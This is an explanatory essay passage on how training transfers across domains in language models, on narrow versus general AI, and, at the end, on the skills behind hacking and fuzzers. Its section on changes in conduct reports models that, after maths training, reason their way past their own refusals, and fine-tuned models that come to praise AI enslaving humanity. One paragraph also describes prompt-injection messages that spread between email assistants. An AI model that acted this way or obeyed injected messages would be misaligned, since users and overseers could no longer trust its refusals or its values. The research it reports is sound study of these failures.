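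Some of the early evidence came from pretraining. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared models pretrained with and without program code and found that code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms. But pretraining is expensive to repeat, and most recent experiments train a finished model further.

### The same maths taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitating only those of a larger model's worked solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned by reinforcement learning (RL), using only feedback on whether each of its final answers was correct.

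The RL method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

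These are some of the results, in percentages:

| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

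Both copies became much better at competition maths and at science. But the fine-tuned copy got worse at programming and at tests that need little reasoning, while the RL copy improved or held steady on everything in the table. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, and those trained by RL again transferred more.

They summarise transfer in an index:

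transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on maths)

The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the original score. The RL copy's relative gains averaged 176% on maths and 52% on the tests that need little reasoning, which gives an index of about 29. The fine-tuned copy's index for the same tests was −41.

The index has a serious weakness, because dividing by a very low original score produces an enormous gain. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, and this one test accounts for almost nine-tenths of the RL copy's total on the other reasoning tests. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured the same untrained model on the same planning test at 54.3. In the earlier experiment, the model may have been able to answer many of the questions, but not in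 a form that the scoring accepted. The fine-tuned copy's 2.3% on HaluEval looks suspicious for a similar reason, since the questions are yes-or-no and guessing should get about half of them right. The copy may have scored so low largely because it had stopped answering briefly, rather than because it had lost knowledge.

The main difference between the two copies remains without the planning test, however. The average on the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and medicine) rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with RL, but only to 37.5 with fine-tuning.

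Huan and colleagues think RL transfers better because it changes the model less. They measured how far training had shifted the model's probabilities for the next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On instruction-following, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for a copy fine-tuned on shorter solutions. When they asked for a resignation email to a boss, RL had changed the ranking of only 14 of the word fragments used. Fine-tuning had changed 158, many of them words typical of maths working, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

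This fits how the two methods work. In RL, the model learns from text it already had some chance of writing, whereas fine-tuning also makes it copy the style of someone else's text. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) mentions another study that gives the same explanation for why RL causes less forgetting, but argues that fine-tuning can do as well with suitable data.

### Longer training and better examples

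Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the fine-tuning half of the experiment with about 20,000 maths problems. After one pass through the data, the results were much the same, with large gains in maths and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other domains fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and even instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

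As the model's scores fell early in training, its answers became extremely long and included unproductive lines of reasoning. The answers became shorter again as scores recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to imitate the style of careful reasoning and only later learns to reason carefully. Repeating examples also helped. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% in science after eight passes through 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8% after a single pass through 20,000.

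Some of the forgetting in earlier studies may therefore have come from stopping training too soon. The quality of the examples matters too. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on the same problems with short, uneven solutions written by people, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also found that better data narrows the gap between fine-tuning and RL, although RL still generalised best. Not every study finds that imitation transfers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) taught a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and the model improved on other mathematical tests only after the RL stage.

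The most informative result in Ren and colleagues' study involves a game called Countdown. The player combines a few given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target, such as 13 from 2, 3 and 7 (2 × 3 + 7). The game requires trial and error but almost no knowledge. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 games with long worked solutions that included dead ends, changes of approach and checks. The model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on competition maths, from 44.1% to 53.0% on science and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. A copy fine-tuned on real maths problems, with tidy solutions but no exploratory working, reached only 17.0% on competition maths.

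Countdown contains no chemistry or programming, so the gains in those subjects can't come from new facts about them. Trying something, noticing that it failed and going back are useful in all these tasks, which makes them what Thorndike and Woodworth called identical elements. The skills transferred much further than they usually do in people. One likely reason is that the model had already learned a good deal of science and programming in pretraining but was using it badly, whereas a child who learns chess doesn't already know a lot of mathematics that they aren't using.

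### Reinforcement learning in several domains

Most RL experiments use only maths or code. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected problems with checkable answers in six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. For each domain, they trained separate copies of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems. They then tested every copy on 13 tasks covering all six domains.

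The model improved at maths, code and science whichever domain it practised, but its gains in logic, simulation and tables mostly required practice in the same domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest this is because the web text used in pretraining is full of maths, code and science. Almost any reinforcement learning would then bring out abilities the model already had in those domains, while it would have to learn the less familiar tasks from scratch. This is plausible, but they did not vary the pretraining to test it. They also chose the checkpoint in each run with the highest average score across all 13 tasks, which makes the transfer look slightly better than it would at an arbitrary checkpoint.

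The difficulty of the training problems also affected the results. Training the smaller model on hard maths instead of a mixture raised its score on competition maths from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on a set of easy programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer who checked only the maths score would not notice the loss.

Later studies also found that transfer is uneven, but they differ on which domains transfer. Yang and colleagues used the same six domains, with 1,000 problems in each. Simulation did gain from other domains in their experiment, by 14.6 points from practice on tables and 5.0 points from practice on maths. Maths, the most popular subject for RL, was among the domains that helped the others least. They then built a training schedule that chooses more often the domains whose gradients agree with those of the rest. It gave results up to 2.8 points higher than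 a schedule based only on how fast the model was learning.

Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the maths problems from Huan and colleagues' experiment to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, with RL. Qwen's planning score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On the use of software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, but the results show that maths practice does not always improve planning.

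Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these results by the strategies the models use. They had a language model classify the method behind each answer to 240 questions. Over 16 attempts at a question, the original Qwen model used 3.24 different methods on average, compared with 2.66 after RL on maths. RL mostly changed how often the model used its existing methods. About 13% of the answers after RL used a method missing from the original model's 16 attempts, but those methods might have appeared in a larger sample.

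In their mathematical model, a change in strategy on a training problem carries over to a new problem to the extent that the two look alike to the network. With a single training problem, the rule is:

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × (its growth factor on the training problem)ᶜ

The exponent c measures the resemblance, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model works forwards from the facts half the time and backwards from the goal half the time. RL on a maths problem raises the probability of working backwards from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, and lowers that of working forwards to 20%, a factor of 0.4. On a planning problem with c = 0.5, the factors become √1.6 = 1.26 and √0.4 = 0.63, so the model works backwards about 67% of the time. If the planning problem can only be solved backwards, the success rate rises from 50% to 67% without any training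 on planning. It drops to 33% if the problem can only be solved forwards, though the model has lost no knowledge.

On the same account, a model can become more reliable and less versatile at once. On competition problems from 2024, the original Qwen model solved 15.7% at the first attempt and the RL model solved 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the original model solved 90.0% and the RL model 83.3%. But on a puzzle that the original model almost never solved, RL raised both success rates.

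If RL in maths mostly brings out methods a model already has, the subject it trains on shouldn't matter much, and some evidence supports this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat requests, scored by a model trained to judge answers, improved maths and code nearly as much as RL on maths itself. The reverse did not hold, because open-ended writing improved much more when a judging model gave the reward than when a program checked the answers.

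When a model is trained on several domains, the results also depend on their order and mixture. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model on maths, science and logic one after another and got an average accuracy of 70% with the best order and 56% with the worst. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which training on maths and puzzles together cut performance on code by 22.56%, while adding code to the mixture prevented the drop. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found little interference when they mixed all six of their domains equally. Models seem to forget most in the domains that their training leaves out.

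The models in these experiments answer single questions, and transfer looks narrower when a model has to act over many steps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others. They usually improved in the others, but by much less than in their own, and sometimes they got worse. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), practice at haggling over prices in one simulated market raised the score in another from 0.174 to 0.491. This is near transfer, because both tasks involve agreeing on a price. A model trained in the second market scored 0.838 there and also improved in the first. But its average change across the five environments it hadn't trained in, including the first market, was about zero, so it must have become slightly worse on average in the other four. Gym-V suggests that such losses may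 occur because a model learns a default strategy in one game that is wrong in the next.

### Changes in conduct

Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Ren and colleagues gave their maths-trained models a set of harmful requests, and the models complied more often than they had before the training. The original models often gave a short refusal, but the trained models would begin with a warning, find a justification in their working (for example, that the request was "for educational purposes") and then answer.

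This kind of reasoning appeared in 6.3% of the original model's responses, 31.0% after training on maths problems with tidy solutions, and 67.3% after training on the same problems with long exploratory working. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and that this habit carried over to its own refusals, which would mean that the same habit made it better at science and less safe.

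Jan Betley and colleagues found a more dramatic case in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions or advice on other subjects. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humanity or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50%.

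Studies of this kind usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual thresholds. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold there to exclude gibberish.

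*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in Betley and colleagues' control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code does not cause it by itself. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security, did not produce it either, even though the code had the same kind of flaws. The code implied something different about whoever wrote it, because someone who gives a teacher the flawed code they asked for is being helpful rather than hiding flaws from a person who trusts them.

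This supports the explanation that the model takes on a malicious persona, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) traces to the original paper. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of writers, kind and cruel, and it presumably has features that distinguish them. Code with a hidden flaw is more likely if the writer means harm. Training can make such code more probable by strengthening the features for a malicious writer, which also affect answers about history or marriage. Training could instead make the model malicious only in code, but the same overview cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

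*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another account, in which fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. If that earlier training was shallow, this might explain why a little fine-tuning has such a large effect. On its own, though, this account doesn't easily explain the controls, because fine-tuning on secure code or educational code should have worn away the safety training too. The two accounts are compatible if examples of malicious behaviour are especially effective at undoing safety training.

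Other researchers have reproduced the effect without fine-tuning on code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) mentions replications that used medical, financial and extreme-sports data. It also cites a finding that misaligned models from separate fine-tuning runs have similar patterns of internal activity associated with the misalignment, and that researchers can use the pattern from one model to suppress bad behaviour in another. One would expect this if different kinds of harmful advice strengthened the same features. It is still unclear whether the same parts of the network produce the pattern each time.

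The effect is less stable than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on small details of the training data. For instance, a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this change came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

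A single rate of misalignment can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a model that has only become less capable may look as if its values have changed. The study measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Betley and colleagues' 20% is therefore best read as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

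### What spreads and what stays put

Methods of reasoning and dispositions have spread furthest in these experiments, while facts appear to spread very little. One test by Cheng, Huang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from healthcare exams and took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, which left it no room to reason first. RL on maths barely changed the scores, moving the Qwen model from 36.1% to 37.0% and Gemma from 39.2% to 38.7%. On graduate-level science, where the models could write out their working, Qwen gained 4.9 points. Better reasoning lets a model do more with the facts it has, but practising maths problems doesn't teach it medical facts such as which drug treats malaria.

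Training in one domain may not teach a model the procedures it needs in another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested four models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. All four were built from the same 7-billion-weight model. Three had been trained by reinforcement learning on maths or on maths and science, and none of these scored above 1.0%, even with marks for partly correct answers. The fourth was the researchers' own model, whose training included such puzzles, and it scored 39.4%. The scores near zero may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, but a model also has to learn the format for each kind of task.

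The gradient formula may explain why some changes spread to other domains and others do not. A habit of checking one's work can affect almost any answer, as can a tendency to help or to harm, so the features behind them are probably active on nearly every input. Changing those features therefore changes the network's behaviour in most domains. The features behind a drug's name or the layout of a puzzle are active on few inputs, and training on other subjects is unlikely to improve them. This is an inference from the pattern of results, and there are exceptions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that even a shift in reasoning methods helped one model and harmed another.

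Good methods don't make up for missing knowledge. Ren and colleagues also trained an older model, InternLM2.5-20B, on their Countdown games. It was larger than Qwen3-14B but initially weaker at reasoning, and its score on competition maths rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Training the same model on maths problems with long worked solutions raised its score to 16.7%.

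## Whether a strong system can be kept narrow

The language models in those experiments had all learned from broad data before anyone trained them on maths or code. Developers can also train a network from random weights on one domain alone. Some of the strongest AI systems are trained this way and can do little outside their domain.

### Games and proteins

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v for the expected result of the game. A tree search then plays out many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. AlphaZero uses the number of times the search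 tried each move to calculate new probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's original ones.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖², with the sum taken over all moves

Here z is the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the search gives one move 75% and another 25%, but the network gives each 50%, this term is 0.69, and matching the search would reduce it to 0.56. The last term penalises large weights.

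After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against it and drew the rest. AlphaZero's learning algorithm is general, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues used the algorithm to train a separate network for each game, and the chess network has no input that could represent a go stone or a sentence. It can't take in a fact about medicine or about the computer it runs on, and nothing in its training would reward it for doing so.

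The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero scored positions by human-devised features, such as pawn structure and king safety. It searched about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. Stockfish's developers have since replaced the handmade scoring with a neural network. When the Stockfish team announced version 18 in 2026, it said the engine was stronger than any human, even on old hardware. For version 19, released later that year, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. Version 19 reports an error and shuts down if it is given an invalid position.

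AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shape that a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds into. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The network takes in the chain's sequence and similar sequences from related proteins, and predicts the 3D position of every atom except hydrogen (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The related sequences help because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together as a protein evolves. AlphaFold learned from a public database of structures that scientists had already worked out. Jumper and colleagues then had it predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences, and trained a new network on a mixture of the known structures and the most confident of these predictions.

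In a blind test on unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, and these estimates correlate at 0.76 with its actual accuracy. This ability is narrow too, because the estimates are only about proteins.

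Narrow training works for chess and protein structure because they share three features. Their inputs form a closed set, since every legal chess position uses the same board and pieces, and proteins are mostly made from the same 20 amino acids. Success has a clear score, either the result of the game or the distance from the measured structure. Data are also plentiful. AlphaZero generates as many games as it needs, while AlphaFold depended on decades of earlier laboratory work by others.

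### Why general models do well in open domains

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) begin by claiming that the most competent AI systems in any domain are general ones. They offer no measurements, and Stockfish and AlphaFold are clear exceptions. The claim is much more plausible for their examples, mathematics and programming. They also note that developers usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, and cite a theorem prover and a computer security model, both from 2025.

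Programming is a more open domain than chess. A request to fix a payroll program might depend on a tax rule, a time zone or what a manager meant by "urgent", so nobody can list in advance everything the system will need to know. Tests can check whether code runs correctly, but not whether it does what the customer wanted. A system trained only on code would also have little chance to learn the ordinary language people use to make requests. A general-purpose model has already learned this from other text, and some of its reasoning methods also apply to programming.

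General models also have a cost advantage, because one expensive round of pretraining can serve thousands of uses. Some of their lead in open domains may therefore come from the money developers have spent on them.

### A narrow skill that needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues looked for a more basic reason that narrow training might fail. They built an artificial task in which a complex skill depends on simpler ones. The network receives a string of 64 zeros and ones, preceded by four switches. Each switch corresponds to a different hidden set of four positions in the string. If only the first switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones in the first set is odd or even. If all four switches are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together.

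The complex skill is easy for a network that already has the simple ones. Suppose the numbers of ones in the four sets are 3, 2, 1 and 1. Three of these four counts are odd, so the total must be odd too (it is 7). A network can therefore work out the four simple answers in its first layer and combine them in its second.

Learning the complex skill directly is much harder because training usually works by strengthening whatever helps a little, and here almost nothing helps until the network has found all 16 positions. With only 15 of them, it still can't do better than guessing, since the last position decides whether the total is odd or even. There are also far more possible combinations, with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

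Forty networks were trained on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the complex one, so only a fifth of their examples were of the complex task. Even so, 27 of them learned it within two billion total examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the complex task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Broad training was therefore far more efficient, even for someone who only wanted a network that could do the complex task.

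The explanation about layers is probably incomplete. Networks with a single hidden layer can't build the second step on the first in the same way, yet 19 out of 40 learned the complex task from the mixture, though more slowly. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and note that developers don't need to train self-driving cars on a large body of text. Many real tasks also reward partial skill. A chess player who sees two moves ahead will beat one who sees only one, so a network can improve at chess in small steps by training on chess alone.

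The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary, but not how often it is. The training was also far narrower than training on the whole internet. The four simple tasks were components of the complex one, so a developer who knew what they were could have taught just those. Nobody has a complete list of the components of a skill such as programming, and training on nearly everything is a way to include them without knowing what they are.

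### Cutting a skill out of a network

A developer who has to train a system broadly can try to remove the unwanted skills afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks on two separate families of tasks, each with three simple skills and a complex one that combined them. They then tried to keep one complex skill and remove the other.

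They pruned each network by switching off each neuron in turn, measuring how much the error on the wanted skill changed, and deleting the neurons that mattered least. Some neurons mattered for both families. After a network was pruned as far as the wanted skill allowed, brief further training often brought back part of the unwanted skill. That training was too short to teach the skill from nothing, so some of the machinery for it must have survived. The result varied a good deal between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some of them pruning removed the unwanted skill for good.

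Skills can overlap like this because ordinary training rewards a network for right answers, not for keeping its skills apart. Michaud and colleagues therefore trained the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty on each neuron equal to the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4, for example, has a penalty of √(9 + 16) = 5. Halving both weights halves the penalty, so it keeps pushing a neuron's weights down steadily, all the way to zero, unless the neuron is helping. In the network they illustrate, this let them prune more heavily without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the other one.

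An alternative to pruning is distillation, in which a small new network (the student) learns to copy the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher). Michaud and colleagues first compared the two on images of handwritten digits, using only the even digits and requiring 97% accuracy. For a given network size, pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. It was also the only method that reliably produced a network with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

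They then tried to make a small language model that only had to predict Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion weights, and then trained it on Python files to repair the damage. They trained the distilled models to imitate an eight-billion-weight model in the same family. Again, pruning needed much less data to reach a given accuracy at a given size.

The comparison favours pruning in one respect. A pruned model keeps weights from its original pretraining, which the comparison doesn't count, while the students started with random weights. It is still the right comparison for someone who already has a general model, and anyone can download one. Michaud and colleagues call the result tentative, partly because they didn't tune the settings for each model size.

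Their strangest finding is that it made little difference which parts of the language model they removed. After enough repair training, a model that had lost random neurons was about as good at Python as one that had lost the neurons least important for Python. If the model had separate neurons for Python and for Roman history, choosing carefully should have produced a model that was better at Python. Their method of choosing may have been too crude to find such a division, but it seems more likely that the skill was spread widely across the network.

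The pruned language models were also never tested on anything except Python. They became smaller and stayed good at that one task, but nobody knows how much other knowledge, such as Roman history, they lost. For safety, that loss matters more than the size. A developer who removes a dangerous skill would have to test for that skill after some retraining, as well as confirm that the useful one still works.

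### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that the best system for any one task will be a specialist, so the AI that predicts protein structures should not also do our laundry. They say that an animal suited to many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. Similarly, they argue, a machine with limited resources has less to devote to each task as it takes on more, until almost nothing is left for any of them.

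AlphaFold is good evidence for this, but the argument about dividing effort assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. In the experiment with the switches, networks that divided their training among five tasks learned the hardest one, while networks trained only on that task failed. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other while others interfere, and language models have shown both effects.

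Goldfeder and colleagues add that many large models are specialised inside. In a "mixture of experts" design, the network sends each word fragment to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Only part of the model works on any given fragment, which saves computation. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this design as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work. But the experts need not correspond to subjects such as law or biology. The developers of Mixtral, a model of this kind, reported in 2024 that they could see no obvious relation between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it.

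Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is less narrow than the slogan about laundry. They want AI that can quickly learn to beat people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They think such a system should first acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data, and they expect this to work better with models that predict how the world changes than with models that predict the next word. But developers already make specialised language models in roughly this way, with general training followed by specialisation, so the dispute is mostly about how to do the general training.

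*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) focuses more on security than on performance. Large models need huge, varied datasets, in which poisoned or private material is hard to spot. A model that accepts longer inputs also gives an attacker more ways to get around its restrictions. Engineers can test a small component with one job much more thoroughly. Experts have had decades to study SHA-256, for example, a standard function whose only job is to turn any file into a short fingerprint. A component with one job also needs few permissions, which limits the damage if someone takes it over.

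This argument is strong where engineers can specify the job exactly. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that many important tasks, including translating and drafting emails, are very hard to specify. Narrow training data do not guarantee safety either. Betley and colleagues' experiments with flawed code showed that specialised training can make a general model less safe.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' economic arguments carry over to AI less well. Adam Smith observed that a pin factory produces more if each worker does only one of the 18 steps, partly because workers then lose less time moving between them. A language model loses no time switching from law to chemistry. David Ricardo showed that a less productive country can still gain by trading, because the more productive one can't make everything at once. A company can run many copies of its best model, so Ricardo's argument applies only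 to the extent that computing power is scarce. When it is scarce, a small specialised model is worth having if it does the job with less computing, even if a larger model would do it slightly better.

They also present a statistical argument against their own position, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities once each, with random errors of variance 1. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But if there are at least three quantities, another rule has a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. The rule is to multiply every measurement by

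1 − (n − 2)/S

where n is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared measurements. With ten quantities and S = 40, this gives 0.8, so a measurement of 5 becomes 4. Estimating everything together therefore beats treating each quantity separately, even though the quantities have nothing to do with one another.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the general method may need more computing and that pooled data may be unsafe. A simpler reply is that the guarantee covers only the total error. If the quantity measured at 5 really was 5, the rule has made that estimate worse. Someone who cares about all ten quantities should pool them, but someone who wants a specialist cares about only one, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a better estimate of any single quantity.

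### Many services instead of one system

Specialists could also be combined. Michaud and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposes that AI could supply every useful ability through a growing collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design, and then stop. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could do almost anything, but no single system would need every skill or long-term goals of its own. Michaud and colleagues think this could be safer, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world.

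The main reply is that something has to combine the services. To organise a conference, a system must break the job into parts, choose a service for each, notice when the hotel is too small for the guests, and start again. Whatever does this has to understand a little about everything, which is the problem Fodor raised for a mind made entirely of modules. Critics add that a single system trained on the whole job may do better than a chain of services, which loses useful information at each handover, and that customers will prefer to give the whole job to one system.

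Drexler's side can answer that a coordinator may be broad without being independent. It could propose a plan, wait for a person to approve it, and keep no goals once the job is finished. That is a reasonable answer about control, but it gives up the idea that every part could be narrow. Language models that use software tools already work somewhat like this, combining the breadth of a general system with the strength of a narrow one. For example, a model that sends a chess position to Stockfish and passes on the reply will play better than any human, even if its own chess is poor.

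### When narrowness is only apparent

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if it offers outsiders few services, however complicated it is inside. By that definition, a language model with trillions of weights is specialised if it only recommends videos to its users. This is a sensible way to describe what customers depend on, but we can learn little from it about what the model can do, because the other abilities are still in the weights and anyone who gets past the interface can use them.

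An email assistant has one job, but if it runs on a general model, it may follow instructions that an attacker has written into a message. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite work showing that such a message can spread from one assistant to another like a computer worm. Stockfish isn't open to this kind of attack, because a chess position can't contain instructions for it to follow.

Fine-tuning can also make a general model look narrow, since the model may fail a test because its style has changed, even though it still has the skill. Brief retraining helps to show whether the skill is gone, as it did in the pruning experiments. If the skill comes back much faster than a new network could learn it, the model had not fully lost it.

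A developer can build a narrow system cheaply if training on the domain alone is enough, as with chess. A narrow system is much more expensive when the skill depends on other skills that nobody can list, because the developer has to pay for broad training and then for removing the unwanted abilities, and may never be sure that the removal worked. Restricting the interface is far cheaper, so a product that does only one thing is poor evidence that the underlying model can do nothing else.

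## What hacking skill is made of, and where AI systems get it

Hacking, also called cracking, means making a computer system do something its owner never meant to allow. A hacker usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program or in how it is set up, and an exploit, which is an input or small program that takes advantage of the flaw. Both narrow programs and general-purpose language models can now do some of this work, though in very different ways.

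### The abilities a hacker uses

Suppose an online shop lets customers type in how many shirts they want. Someone reading the shop's code sees that it multiplies this number by the price and charges the result to the customer's card. The programmer probably never imagined an order for minus three shirts, so the reader guesses that such an order might make the shop pay the customer. The reader then places one on a test copy of the shop to see what happens.

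Even this toy case takes three abilities, and none of them is unique to hackers. Every programmer reads code. Guessing what its author overlooked is much like looking for a counterexample to a mathematical claim or a loophole in a tax law. Testing the guess is ordinary debugging.

Real break-ins often take more than finding a single flaw. One flaw might reveal customers' order numbers, and another might let anyone with an order number change the delivery address. Each is minor, but a thief who combines them can redirect parcels. Chaining flaws like this is a kind of planning. A hacker who gets into one computer in a company must then work out what the other machines are for and which ones can be reached. Some break-ins need no software flaw because the hacker persuades an employee to hand over a password, which requires understanding what the employee believes.

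The part of hacking skill that is specific to security is mostly knowledge. Experienced hackers know many kinds of mistake that programmers make, how computers arrange their memory and what the common defences do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, observe that most people who find and exploit flaws reuse known kinds of flaw rather than invent new techniques. These familiar patterns resemble a chess master's chunks, except that a master's chunks are useless outside chess, while programmers and network administrators also need much of what a hacker knows.

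### Machines that hack without language

A fuzzer is a program that finds flaws in other programs by trial and error. It starts with a few valid inputs, such as ordinary image files, and makes thousands of altered copies by changing, deleting or repeating small parts. It opens each copy in the program under test and records every crash. A crash often means that the program read or wrote memory it shouldn't have, and an attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the computer.

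Random changes alone would rarely get far. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with the letters BOOM. Each character can have 256 values, so a random four-character opening is right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input triggers, and they keep any input that reaches a new part. If the program checks the letters one at a time, a file that begins with B gets slightly further, and the fuzzer makes further changes to that file. As long as the fuzzer is changing the right character, each letter takes about 256 attempts, so the whole word takes about 1,000.

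This only works if partial success can be detected. A fuzzer makes little progress if the program it is testing has to unpack a compressed file first, because almost any change to the file makes it unreadable. Similarly, Michaud and colleagues' network failed to learn its 16-position task directly because finding 15 of the positions was no better than finding none.

A more targeted method, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra. It follows the possible routes through a program and notes the conditions for taking each one. If a crash happens only when 3x + 7 = 52, the method solves the equation and tries 15. Its weakness is that every yes-or-no decision in the program can double the number of routes, so 30 decisions in a row can produce about a billion.

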